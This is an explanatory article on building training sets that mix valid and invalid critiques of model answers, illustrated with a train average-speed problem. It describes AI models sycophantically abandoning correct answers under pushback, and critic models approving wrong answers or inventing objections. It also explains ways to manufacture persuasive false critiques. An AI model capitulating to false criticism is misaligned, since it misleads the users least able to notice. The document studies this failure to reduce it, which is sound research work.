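# Training sets that mix valid and invalid critiques of model answers

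## What is a mixed critique set, and why include critiques that are wrong?

People often have large language models revise their answers in response to criticism from a user, a second model acting as reviewer, or a program such as a test suite. A mixed critique set is a set of training examples for this revision step in which some of the criticism is right and some is wrong. It is meant to teach a model to tell good criticism from bad, because models often give up correct answers in response to mistaken criticism.

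The *author* is the model that writes an answer, receives a critique and decides whether to revise. The *critic* is the model, person or program that writes the critique. A *critique* is the critic's text about the answer, and it may object to the answer or approve it. A critique is *valid* when its claims about the answer are true and *invalid* when any of them is false. The most common false claim is that a right answer is wrong. Each example has a *validity label* that records whether its critique is valid, and the *valid share* is the fraction of critiques in the set that are valid.

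For example, a school problem might ask for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 3 hours and then 80 km in 1 hour. The train goes 260 km in 4 hours, so the answer is 65 km/h. The tempting mistake is to average the speeds of the two legs, 60 and 80 km/h, and get 70 km/h. That would be correct only if the two legs had lasted equally long.

### The training record

Here are two records built on the train problem, one with a valid critique and one with an invalid critique.

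| Field | Valid critique | Invalid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the train's average speed? | What is the train's average speed? |
| First answer | (60 + 80)/2 = 70 km/h | 260/4 = 65 km/h |
| Critique | "70 is wrong. The train spent three hours at 60 km/h and only one at 80, so the two speeds cannot count equally. Divide the whole distance by the whole time." | "65 is wrong. The train ran at 60 km/h and then at 80, and the average of two speeds lies halfway between them, at 70. Your method gives the slow leg too much weight." |
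| Validity label | valid | invalid |
| Target response | Accepts the point and changes the answer to 65 km/h | Keeps 65 km/h and explains that the midpoint works only for legs of equal duration |

The author model reads the question, the first answer and the critique, and is trained toward the target response. It doesn't need to see the label, which the builder of the set uses to decide what kind of target to write. Both critiques open with the same flat verdict and offer a reason that sounds like arithmetic, so the model has to check the reasons to know which critique deserves a revision.

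Most training on feedback uses a shorter record. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, describes it as a triple: the input, a critique of an initial response, and the revised output. The record doesn't show whether the critique is valid, and including a revised output implies that the initial response needed revising. The survey warns that models that see the critique during training may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones.

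### Right verdicts and true claims

A critique contains a verdict (the answer is right, or it is wrong) and usually some reasons, and one can be correct when the other is not. For example, a critic who says that 70 is wrong because 180 divided by 3 is 50 has reached the right verdict through a false claim. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where in training models become sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), produces such rebuttals on purpose. When the model's first answer was wrong, a second model writes "convincing-sounding (but fabricated)" support for the correct answer, including a citation. That rebuttal counts as valid if critiques are labeled by their verdicts, but not if they are labeled by their claims.

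The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as reviewers of software patches that look right but are wrong. One configuration accepted 28 wrong patches, despite having named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The study also counted false alarms, which are rejections of patches that its label rule marked as correct. Nine of these involved patches that share a defect with the official fix, so the reviewer's complaint may well have been true even though the study counted it as a mistake.

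Some labels are finer than valid or invalid. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) sorts flawed criticisms by type: the content had no flaw, or the critic described a real flaw inaccurately, misjudged its severity, or suggested a repair that would introduce an error. Its scale runs from 0 for an accurate point to 5 for criticism of flawless content, with 4 for a wrong description or suggestion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a simpler binary label for a sample of 49 instances, marking a critique 1 if it accurately identified issues in the response and 0 otherwise. Sets built from questions with known answers often label only the verdict, since it can be checked against the answer key without extra work.

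### Four cases, and which of them datasets contain

If the verdict alone decides validity, every critique falls into one of four cases.

| | Critique approves | Critique objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right (65)** | Valid: "260 km in 4 hours is 65 km/h." The author should keep the answer. | Invalid: "65 is wrong, the midpoint is 70." The author should keep the answer. |
| **Answer wrong (70)** | Invalid: "70 is halfway between 60 and 80, as it should be." The author should revise. | Valid: "70 is wrong, the legs lasted different times." The author should revise. |

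An author that changes a correct answer to a wrong one after an invalid critique commits a *false reversal*. Fixing a wrong answer after a valid critique is a *successful correction*. The opposite failure to a false reversal is *over-resistance*, where training has taught the author to distrust criticism in general, so it rejects valid critiques too.

Several datasets that teach revision include only valid critiques. *Double-Checker* (2025), which trains reasoning models to criticise and refine their own work, has one record format for right answers (question, answer, critique, and filler where a revision would go) and another for wrong answers (question, answer, critique, new reasoning, new answer). It also prompts the critic differently for right and wrong answers, so the critic's verdict should always be correct. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a reviewer marks each step of a customer-service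 agent as a pass or a misstep. The short form of the reviewer's instructions asks for an explanation only after a misstep, so approved steps come with no text to learn from. The shortest critique in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) says only that the solution is incorrect.

Some builders go further and deliberately remove invalid critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one, even though the weak critic will sometimes mislead it. The strong model writes a refined answer after seeing each critique, and the critique stays in the set only if that answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. Without the separate check, a mistaken objection to the answer 65 could stay in the set if the strong model ignored it and kept its answer. This filtering is a sensible way to get clean guidance, but it also discards the examples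 from which an author could learn to reject invalid critiques.

Other sets include both right and wrong first answers, but every critique is an objection. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) generated conversations in which a simulated user always challenges the model's answer. The model should change its answer in half of the conversations and confirm it in the other half. The paired rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* also challenge both right and wrong answers. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) drew a similar test pool from a hard academic exam, with 238 hints that point out a real error and 238 that challenge a correct answer.

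*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering every case in the table. During reinforcement learning on science questions, the system picks opposing, neutral or supportive feedback at random, regardless of the first answer's quality, so all four cases arise. But the feedback comes from templates that, by design, contain no knowledge of the task. It can include a statement that 65 is wrong, but never an argument that the speeds should have equal weight. None of these datasets gives the author a reasoned approval of a wrong answer.

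### How often critics are wrong, and what authors do about it

Invalid critiques matter because critics regularly produce them. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, and that false positives were the most common reason, at 43.3%. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measured how often a reviewer's warning pointed to a real error in two designs for teams of models solving mathematics problems. The rates were 86.1% and 64.4%, so about one warning in seven was false in one design and more than one in three in the other.

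Reviewers produce both kinds of invalid critique without being asked to. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example of each. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, a reviewer asserted an unjustified formula that gives 42, while the reference answer is 38. In another problem, the weakest reviewer in the study endorsed a wrong solution by restating its steps in polished language and confirming a final answer of 6, while the reference answer was 133.

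A builder who wants invalid critiques in a training set can keep the ones a critic produces when asked to be accurate (*sampled critiques*). The builder can also tell a critic to argue for a wrong answer or against a right one (*assigned critiques*), or take a correct critique and insert an error or replace part of it (*altered critiques*).

Experiments from October and November 2026 show that current models handle mistaken criticism badly. In Bui's tests, five Gemini models judged whether a software patch met each of its requirements, then read a complaint that named no failing case. They reversed their judgement on 12.2% of the requirements that the patch did satisfy. In a smaller test with finished reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led the models to break 41 of 75 passing drafts. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke all 15 of its drafts, while the newest model, 4.0 Argon, broke none, although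 Argon still reversed its judgement on roughly a tenth of the satisfied patch requirements.

Mistaken advice misleads a model much more often when it comes with reasons. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) added a note naming a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, almost never misses. When the note included a persuasive false argument and came before the question, errors rose from 1% to 67%. A note without an argument had the most effect just before the model answered, where the error rate was 21.7%. These notes are not quite critiques, because the model had not yet committed to an answer. Putting the model's own correct worked answer into the conversation before the note removed most of the effect of the note without an argument, but only about half the effect of the false argument. Models also differ greatly in how easily such notes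 mislead them. Ni cites a measurement by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Models can also abandon correct answers when they have the evidence in front of them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence and had a user insist on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 items gpt-oss answered correctly without this pressure, it failed to answer 67 correctly under it. Among those 67, it declined to answer more often (34 items) than it adopted the user's claim (19 items).

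When a model retracts a correct answer because a user doubts it, it harms that user. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that this user is the person least able to notice that the retraction is wrong.

But a model that ignored every challenge would be no better. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a full response, the models abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their right answers, depending on model and benchmark. They also corrected between 33.7% and 49.6% of their wrong ones, and accuracy rose in most settings. A useful remedy has to make models abandon fewer right answers without making them correct fewer wrong ones.

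### Why models might learn to give way

In 2023, Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, which gave ten models classification tasks, challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?", and recorded whether the model changed it. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. Laban and colleagues suggested that the cause lies in the training data, where natural challenges may be rare and may mostly follow real errors that the model then has to correct. A model trained on such data would learn "to lazily flip" whenever someone questions it.

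Suppose 95 of every 100 objections in a training corpus follow a real error. A model that revises its answer after every objection is then right to do so 95 times, and checking each objection carefully could improve its decision in at most the other five cases.

This is still a hypothesis. Laban and colleagues give no count of challenges in any corpus, and they say their work does not settle where the behaviour comes from. They discuss a rival account, that human raters prefer agreeable answers and that training on their preferences teaches models the behaviour. The datasets described above have the suspected slant, but they are specialised, so they are weak evidence of what general training corpora contain. One result in the FlipFlop data is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones (GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its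 wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones), and a model that had learned only "challenged means wrong" would show no such gap. Bui's measurements fit the hypothesis better, because a bare complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong.

Whatever its origin, the slant is a problem in a training set. If every critique is valid, the author can fit every example by following the verdict, changing the answer after an objection and keeping it after an approval. If every critique is invalid, doing the opposite works just as well. Either way, the critic's reasons don't affect the target, so the author can fit the examples without using them.

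When a training set mixes valid and invalid critiques, "70 is wrong" and "65 is wrong" call for different responses, and the model can't tell from the verdict alone whether to change its answer. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about tone. They argue that a model that sees only opposition can learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized, while one that sees only support can learn to always keep its first answer.

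Even with a mixture, the author can learn to respond correctly without evaluating the critique. An author that can solve the train problem from scratch may do so and ignore the critic, which gives the right response in all four cases. It may also find a *shortcut cue*, a surface feature such as tone or length that predicts the validity label in the training set but not in use. If the invalid critiques happen to be the long ones, learning to reject long critiques is easier than learning why the midpoint fails.

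## How can an invalid critique be written on purpose?

With both assigned and altered critiques, the builder has either the correct answer to the question or the original wording of the critique, which the author model lacks. The builder can therefore usually label the result as invalid without having anyone check it.

### Choosing a wrong answer to argue for

A critic assigned to write an invalid critique needs a wrong answer to defend. A random wrong answer, such as an average speed of 12 km/h for the train, is a poor choice because no capable author will believe it.

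In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem when they built CriticBench, a benchmark of how well models find flaws in answers. They wanted wrong solutions that would fool a model. For school mathematics questions, they sampled 64 solutions from each model and picked one that reached the most frequent wrong answer, preferring solutions with more reasoning steps. Majority voting doesn't work for programs, so they chose failing programs that passed the most unit tests.

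Luo and colleagues had critics assess these solutions rather than argue for them, but the same procedure also works for finding a tempting wrong answer for a critic to defend. Suppose a model answers the train question 64 times and gets 65 km/h in 45 of them, 70 in 15 and something else in 4. The critic should then argue for 70, the most common wrong answer.

The same counts show whether the question is worth using. Luo and colleagues define a question's correctness rate as

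$$\text{correctness rate} = \frac{\text{samples with the right answer}}{\text{samples with the most common wrong answer}}$$

For the train question, the rate is 45/15 = 3. The selected questions had rates close to 1, meaning that models gave the two answers about equally often. A critique set could use the same rule, since an author that answers 65 every time can ignore the critic.

This way of choosing can mislabel critiques when the answer key contains mistakes. Luo and colleagues warn that questions which models consistently get wrong may have wrong reference answers. On such a question, a critic who argues for the supposedly wrong answer may write a valid critique, which then enters the training set labeled as invalid. Taking the most popular wrong answer makes this more likely, because that answer may well be the correct one.

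Verdicts are easier to falsify than numerical answers. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small model that grades other models' answers. Its developers started from 16 public datasets in which each answer already had a verdict, and paired each verdict with a false one. A "yes" became a "no", and a preference for response A became a preference for response B. On a five-point scale, they picked a score at least two points from the original, so a 2 became a 4 or a 5.

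### Telling the critic what to argue

*Atla Selene Mini* asked a model to write two concise, clear and actionable critiques, one in favour of the true verdict and the other in favour of the false one.

The instruction, adapted to the train problem, would contain the question, the author's answer of 65 km/h and the assigned conclusion of 70, and would ask for a short, specific critique that argues for 70. A critic that complies might write: "65 is wrong. The question asks for the average of the speeds at which the train travelled. It travelled at 60 and at 80, and the average of those is 70. Distance over time gives how far the train got per hour, which is not what the question asks for."

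The same argument, with a new opening, can also serve as an approval for an author that answered 70. The revision datasets lack this case, a reasoned approval of a wrong answer. The Selene Mini data contain such approvals, because the developers generated an argument for "yes" whenever they flipped a "no". However, they used the critiques to train a judge and report no experiment that isolates the effect of the false ones.

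In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge can get the truth from an expert who may be defending a wrong answer, and learned a lot about how to make models argue for falsehoods. In their "consultancy" setup, a model reads a science-fiction story and argues for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge, a model or a person, hasn't read the story. One answer is correct, and the other is the "best distractor", the wrong option that human annotators picked as the most tempting. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for both answers.

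They recommend that when two models debate, the one arguing for the wrong answer should get the same prompt as the one arguing for the right answer. Their reasons also apply to critiques. A model that learns its answer is false is more likely to give up. Different prompts can also cause subtle differences in behaviour that show the judge which model is lying. In a training set, such differences would become shortcut cues. For example, if the builder told only the dishonest critics to be persuasive, the author could learn that persuasive critiques are invalid.

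Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for persuasiveness. The consultant wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model that hadn't seen the story estimated how likely each was to win over a judge. Only the version it rated highest went into the transcript. This helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right answers, so judges became less accurate as the selection became stronger. With the most persuasive consultants, human judges chose the right answer 78% of the time and model judges 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

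In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they erred because they could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. An assigned critique can therefore consist almost entirely of true statements and still reach a false conclusion, and a builder who checks it one sentence at a time may find little to object to. An author is better placed than these judges because it can usually see everything the critic sees, so we can't infer from the judges' error rates how often an author would give in to the same arguments.

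### When the critic doesn't comply

Critics asked for an invalid critique sometimes refuse, concede halfway through, or end up giving the right answer. In the train example, a critic might write: "Halfway between 60 and 80 is 70, although the legs lasted different times, so strictly speaking the figure is 65." If the training set labeled this critique invalid, the author would learn to reject a correct explanation.

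Khan and colleagues chose a dataset of long stories because these contain many quotes that can make a wrong answer look true. On sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, models had great difficulty constructing a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and they often conceded or admitted the errors they had introduced. Changing the prompt didn't solve this. Even with the stories, one small rewording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. Khan and colleagues attribute the concessions to training that rewards honesty, and expect that models trained only to be helpful would argue better.

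This is awkward for anyone building a mixed critique set, because questions with short, checkable answers are the easiest to label but also the hardest to write false arguments for. However, the models were no newer than GPT-4-Turbo, and later ones may comply more or less often.

A filter can remove the failures. Refusals are easy to find, but searching for the right answer isn't enough to catch a concession, because a critique that argues against the right answer, 65, also has to mention it. A better check is to have another model read the critique and report which answer it supports. The builder keeps the critique only if that is the assigned answer.

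*Atla Selene Mini* describes a checker of this kind, built because critiques sometimes disagreed with the verdicts they were supposed to defend. The disagreement affected 0.8% of the evaluations with a true verdict and 23.7% of those with a false one. Only the inconsistent evaluations with true verdicts were removed. Keeping the others seems to have done little harm, since the finished model's critiques and verdicts disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 evaluations. But the training method used the evaluations with false verdicts only as examples of what to make less likely. In a mixed critique set, the invalid critique has to match its label. At the same rate of disagreement, and without a filter, nearly one in four critiques written to defend an assigned answer would argue for something else.

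Selecting for persuasiveness probably also removes some of these failures, since a critic who concedes is unlikely to convince anyone. But it takes sixteen attempts to get each surviving critique, which is a lot if the builder only wants to filter out these failures.

### Replacing a true detail

An invalid critique can be made by altering a correct one. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to criticise captions that a model had written for short videos. Each critique explained what was wrong with the caption and how to fix it. The researchers then damaged these critiques in controlled ways to measure how much critique quality matters for training.

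For a replacement error, a language model received the captioning guidelines, the caption and the annotator's critique. It had to replace one factual detail or suggestion in the critique with something plausible but wrong, while keeping the structure and tone. It also had to keep phrases of the form "not X", because these identify the caption's actual mistake. For example, "the man wears black, not white" would become "the man wears blue, not white".

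Following the same instructions, a writer might change the valid critique of the answer 70 to read: "70 is wrong. The train spent three hours at 60 km/h and only one at 80, so the two speeds cannot count equally. Weight each speed by the distance covered at it." Only the last sentence has changed. Weighting by distance gives (180 × 60 + 80 × 80)/260, or about 66.2 km/h, which is closer to the correct answer than 70 but still wrong.

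An author that follows this advice replaces one wrong answer with another. This is neither a false reversal, because the first answer was already wrong, nor a successful correction. The author should have accepted the objection, rejected the repair and answered 65. A builder who labels critiques by their verdict alone would call this one valid, because 70 is wrong. Replacement errors are therefore useful only if the set records which claim is false, and the builder only has to compare the two versions to find it.

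### Inserting a false one

To create an insertion error, Cen and colleagues had the model add one incorrect or irrelevant detail at a random position in the critique without deleting anything. The addition had to be concrete and blend in with the surrounding text. If the caption needed no correction, the model had to invent one.

Inventing a correction to a right answer can lead the model that gave the answer to change it to a wrong one. For example, the true approval "260 km in 4 hours is 65 km/h" might become "260 km in 4 hours is 65 km/h, but the train also stands for half an hour between the legs, and that belongs in the total time." A model that accepts this correction will divide by 4.5 and answer 57.8. It can reject the correction by rereading the question, which mentions no stop.

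One rule for insertions could create a shortcut cue. Cen and colleagues told the model to prefer affirmative sentences and avoid statements such as "there is no...", but their annotators often wrote such statements, for instance that a surfer's shorts have no red patch. If a set mixed the annotators' critiques with the insertions, an author could learn to trust negative statements without checking what they deny.

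The inserted details also may not be false. The model that wrote them received the caption and the critique but not the video, so it could describe something that was in the video. The instructions also allowed details that were merely irrelevant. Replacement is more likely to produce a false detail, because the new detail usually contradicts one that a trained annotator has confirmed, for example by saying that a man wears blue when he wears black.

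Cen and colleagues also damaged critiques in two ways that add no false claim. They removed one of the corrections, or kept the complaint and removed the advice on how to fix it. What remains is still true, so these critiques are valid, if less useful. But when a critique consisted of a single correction, the model had to replace it with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. That statement is a false approval, so labeling all deletions as valid would mislabel these critiques.

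### What damaged critiques did to training

Cen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each version of the critiques. The model learned to write captions, to write critiques and to tell better captions from worse ones. The table gives its accuracy at choosing the better of two captions and the overlap between its captions and the reference captions (BLEU-4, where higher is better).

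| Critiques used in training | Chose the better caption | Caption overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Checked human critiques | 89.8% | 18.2 |
| Advice removed | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| One correction removed | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| False detail inserted or substituted | 47.1% | 12.1 |
| Invented without seeing the video | 44.5% | 10.9 |

False details did more damage than missing ones and pushed the model's choices slightly below chance. However, the training data didn't label the critiques as faulty, and part of the model's task was to write critiques like them. The results therefore apply to training on unlabeled invalid critiques, and an author trained to reject the same critiques might learn something different.

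The last row of the table comes from another method. Cen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the caption, told it to pretend that it had watched the video, and asked for detailed feedback. This takes one model call and doesn't require a true critique to start from. But the builder doesn't know which of the imagined details are false. The method also works only when there is evidence to hide, so it wouldn't work on the train problem, where the text contains everything a critic needs to find the solution.

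### Damage to tone, detail and accuracy

Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, altered feedback on scientific papers. They started from reviewers' comments that the papers' writers had accepted and promised to act on. A model, GPT-5 mini, then rewrote each comment in five ways, each meant to spoil a single quality:

- *Generic*: every detail specific to the paper disappears.
- *Vague*: the references to the paper remain, but the concrete questions and guidance disappear.
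- *Inaccurate*: the comment makes plausible but false claims about the paper.
- *Non-essential*: the comment turns to peripheral or stylistic matters.
- *Unsupportive*: the wording becomes blunt or dismissive.

Only the inaccurate rewrites are designed to be invalid. A rude or vague comment can be correct. Rude rewrites might still be valuable in a mixed critique set, because if some valid critiques are dismissive and some invalid ones are courteous, the author can't use tone to tell them apart.

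To check the rewrites, Mun and colleagues gave them to another model in random order, together with the original comment. The model had to identify which quality had been made worse, and to rate from 1 to 3 how clearly it was worse and how well the other qualities were preserved. It correctly identified 99.2% of the inaccurate rewrites but only 62.5% of the generic ones. Mun and colleagues discarded rewrites that the model misidentified or that scored too low.

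The inaccurate rewrites scored 2.48 out of 3 for preserving other qualities, the lowest of the five. Adding false claims seems to have changed the comments in other ways too, and an author could learn to recognise those changes instead of the false claims.

The 99.2% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both the rewriting model and the checking model were given only the paper's title and abstract. The checker could detect that a rewrite had altered the facts in the original comment, but it couldn't verify a claim about, say, an experiment in the appendix. Some of the invented claims may therefore have been true.

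Mun and colleagues used these rewrites as the worse response in preference pairs when training a model to write feedback. The model improved, but that training stage also used pairs made from real comments, so it is unknown how much the rewrites contributed.

### Planting the error in the answer

A mixed set also needs valid critiques, which can be slow to produce. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review a model's answer to a programming task and write a critique, and still missed many bugs.

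An error is easier to describe if you inserted it yourself. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. A critique made this way is valid as long as the edit really did break the code. The researchers also asked the contractors to confirm that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

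They used the descriptions as reference critiques while training a critic for code. When no bug is known, contractors may fail to notice what a critique has missed or struggle to verify an obscure claim. A known bug gives them something to look for, but its description may not be the best possible critique. Contractors sometimes rated a model's critique as more helpful than their own.

A model can also plant the errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to corrupt answers by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. In the same call, the model records what it changed and writes three pieces of feedback on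 the corrupted answer: an explanation of how to fix it, a description of the problem without a fix, and a bare statement that the answer is wrong.

For the train problem, the builder would give the model the correct solution and ask for one small change that makes it wrong without disturbing the rest of the text. The model might add 180 and 80 to get 250 instead of 260, and so get 62.5 km/h. The matching critique would be: "The two distances are added wrongly, which makes the total 10 km too short."

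How reliably corrupting an answer makes it invalid depends heavily on the task. Annotators working with Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked 96 corrupted answers. They found that the corruption had made the answer invalid in 92.2% of cases for difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, but in only 59.4% for creative writing. This isn't surprising, since a story is usually still acceptable after a name in it is changed. When the corruption fails, the feedback criticizes an answer that is still fine, and the builder has labeled an invalid critique as valid.

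Planted errors can also be too easy to fix without a critique. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the corrupted answers when asked to improve them without any feedback, and 95.6% when told how to fix them, so an author this strong rarely needs the critique. Feedback mattered more for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On a sample of the questions, it repaired 49.2% of the errors unaided, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told the solution. A builder who wants the author to rely on critiques should plant errors that the author can't find by itself, which was the purpose of the contractors' test against a model critic.

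### Re-pairing a true critique with another answer

Once a builder has planted an error in a solution, making an invalid critique takes almost no extra work. The builder can use re-pairing, which means attaching a critique that is true of one answer to another answer that it doesn't fit. For example, the objection that the two distances are added wrongly is true of the corrupted solution but false of the original, which gets 260 km.

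Re-pairing puts the same text in the set twice, once as a valid critique and once as an invalid one, so its length, tone and vocabulary can't predict the label. Assigned and altered critiques lack this advantage, because a critic or an editor writes new text for the invalid side, and that text may differ from valid critiques in ways the builder didn't intend.

The disadvantage is that a bad match is easy to notice. If the critique had said "180 and 80 make 260, not 250", an author whose solution never mentions 250 could dismiss it without doing any arithmetic. The author would learn to check whether a critique is about its own answer, which is useful but won't help against a critic who has read the answer carefully and argues badly. Re-pairing works best with critiques that describe an error without quoting it, attached to solutions that follow nearly the same steps as the original.

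A critique that calls an answer wrong must be invalid if it is moved to a correct answer, but it may still be valid if it is moved to another wrong answer, because both answers may contain the mistake it describes. For example, if two students both make the mistake of averaging 60 and 80, the same objection applies to both. A builder who re-pairs critiques among wrong answers therefore has to check each pair, which removes most of the work that re-pairing saves.

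### Which method to use

The methods differ in what the builder must already have, and in what can go wrong with the label.

| Method | Cost | Control over the error | Is the result really invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned critique | An answer key, one or more model calls, and a check that the critic complied | The builder sets the conclusion, and the critic chooses the false step | Yes, if the key is right and the check works |
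| Replacement | A true critique and one model call | High: one known detail changes | Usually, because the new detail contradicts a true one |
| Insertion | A true critique and one model call | The builder can set the topic and position of the false detail | Doubtful if the editing model can't see the evidence |
| Re-pairing | A true critique and a second answer, with no new text | Limited to errors that someone has already described | Yes if the second answer is right, uncertain if it is wrong |

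The effort needed to produce a true critique varies widely. The annotators for Cen and colleagues needed between one and a half and three months of paid training, and then spent about fifteen minutes on each video. Altering their critiques afterwards took almost no effort by comparison. Assigned critiques will usually take less work in a domain with an answer key and no stock of expert critiques. Replacement makes more sense where experts have already written critiques but nobody can write down a single correct answer, as with captions or paper reviews.

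The choice of method also depends on which mistake the model that wrote the answer should stop making. If it gives up correct answers too easily, it needs objections to correct answers. Assigned critiques, re-pairing and insertions into approvals all supply these directly. Replacement errors mostly come attached to wrong answers, so they teach the model to accept an objection without accepting the proposed repair. Critiques made in any of these ways may or may not resemble the ones that real critics write.

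Combining methods can make the label predictable from the answer alone. Suppose all the valid critiques in a set concern answers with planted errors, and all the invalid ones concern unedited answers. An author that can recognise an edited answer can then predict the label without reading the critique. McAleese and colleagues found that small models struggled to tell tampered code from untampered code, but that performance improved steadily with size. Re-pairing doesn't help, because both records contain the same critique and only the edited answer differs. The builder can prevent this by also attaching invalid critiques, such as an approval or a false repair, to some of the edited answers, and by including valid critiques of the author's own mistakes.

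## How can invalid critiques be collected from critics that err unprompted?

A builder can also collect invalid critiques without asking for them. A critic that is trying to be accurate reviews many right and wrong answers, and the builder labels each critique as valid or invalid and keeps both kinds. With enough answers, this produces approvals and objections for both right and wrong answers, including reasoned approvals of wrong ones.

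Invalid critiques are less likely to differ in tone from valid ones when the critic gets the same prompt every time and errs by accident than when it is told to write an invalid critique. But nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, so whoever builds the training set has to check each critique's reasons as well as its verdict.

### A large set with its mistakes left in

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, built a set this way for another purpose, to train models to write critiques. They took 50,000 questions with answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites, and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. They told GPT-4o that it was a science expert and that a student was trying to solve the question, and asked it to briefly explain whether the answer was correct and end with "right" or "wrong".

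They inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. In these, the critic misjudged correct steps, missed errors, or explained something imprecisely. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The share of wrong verdicts is probably lower, because an imprecise explanation can accompany a correct verdict.

Wang and colleagues estimate that over half of the original answers were wrong, but GPT-4o judged only about 44% of all the answers wrong. If both figures are right, GPT-4o approved a wrong answer in at least 6% of the set, or 3,000 critiques.

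In one example, the answer correctly explains why a proof about random points on a high-dimensional sphere fails. GPT-4o's critique gives much the same explanation, says the student could have been clearer, and concludes that the answer is "wrong". Nearly every sentence of the critique is true, and it is invalid only because of its verdict.

In another example, a student solves the equation 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0 and gets the wrong roots. GPT-4o invents a multiplication to connect two lines of the solution that don't follow from each other, then approves the result. The correction Wang and colleagues print is also wrong. They accept the student's value of 238 for 4ac, which should be 192.64, so they miss the correct roots, (−25 ± i√4191)/86. Even people who are looking for an error can misidentify it, so checking critiques by hand won't produce perfect labels.

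### Finding a critic that makes mistakes

The simplest choice of critic is a weaker model. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested whether models would find fault with 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of them as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. The differences between models were not statistically significant with so few queries.

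A builder can also withhold information from a capable critic. *Beyond Corrected Actions* had Gemma 4 31B review the same customer-service conversations with and without privileged information, which included the correct reference actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. Without it, the model had only the conversation, company policy and list of tools that the agent had. The researchers then trained smaller agents on each set of critiques and corrections and measured how many tasks they completed.

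| Agent | Before training | Reviewer without privileged information | Reviewer with privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

Withholding the information from the reviewer lowered the agents' success rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. When the reviewer kept the information but got minimal instructions instead of detailed ones, the drop was smaller for the two Gemma agents, and Nemotron's success rate did not fall. The reviewer probably made more mistakes without the information, but the researchers measured only the agents' success, not the accuracy of the critiques. The critiques may also have become less specific.

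Since both reviewers judge the same steps, a builder can look for invalid critiques among the objections that the uninformed reviewer raises against steps that the informed reviewer passes. Some of these objections will still be true. The informed reviewer had detailed instructions to pass harmless slips and to pass when in doubt, so it may have passed a step with a real but unimportant flaw.

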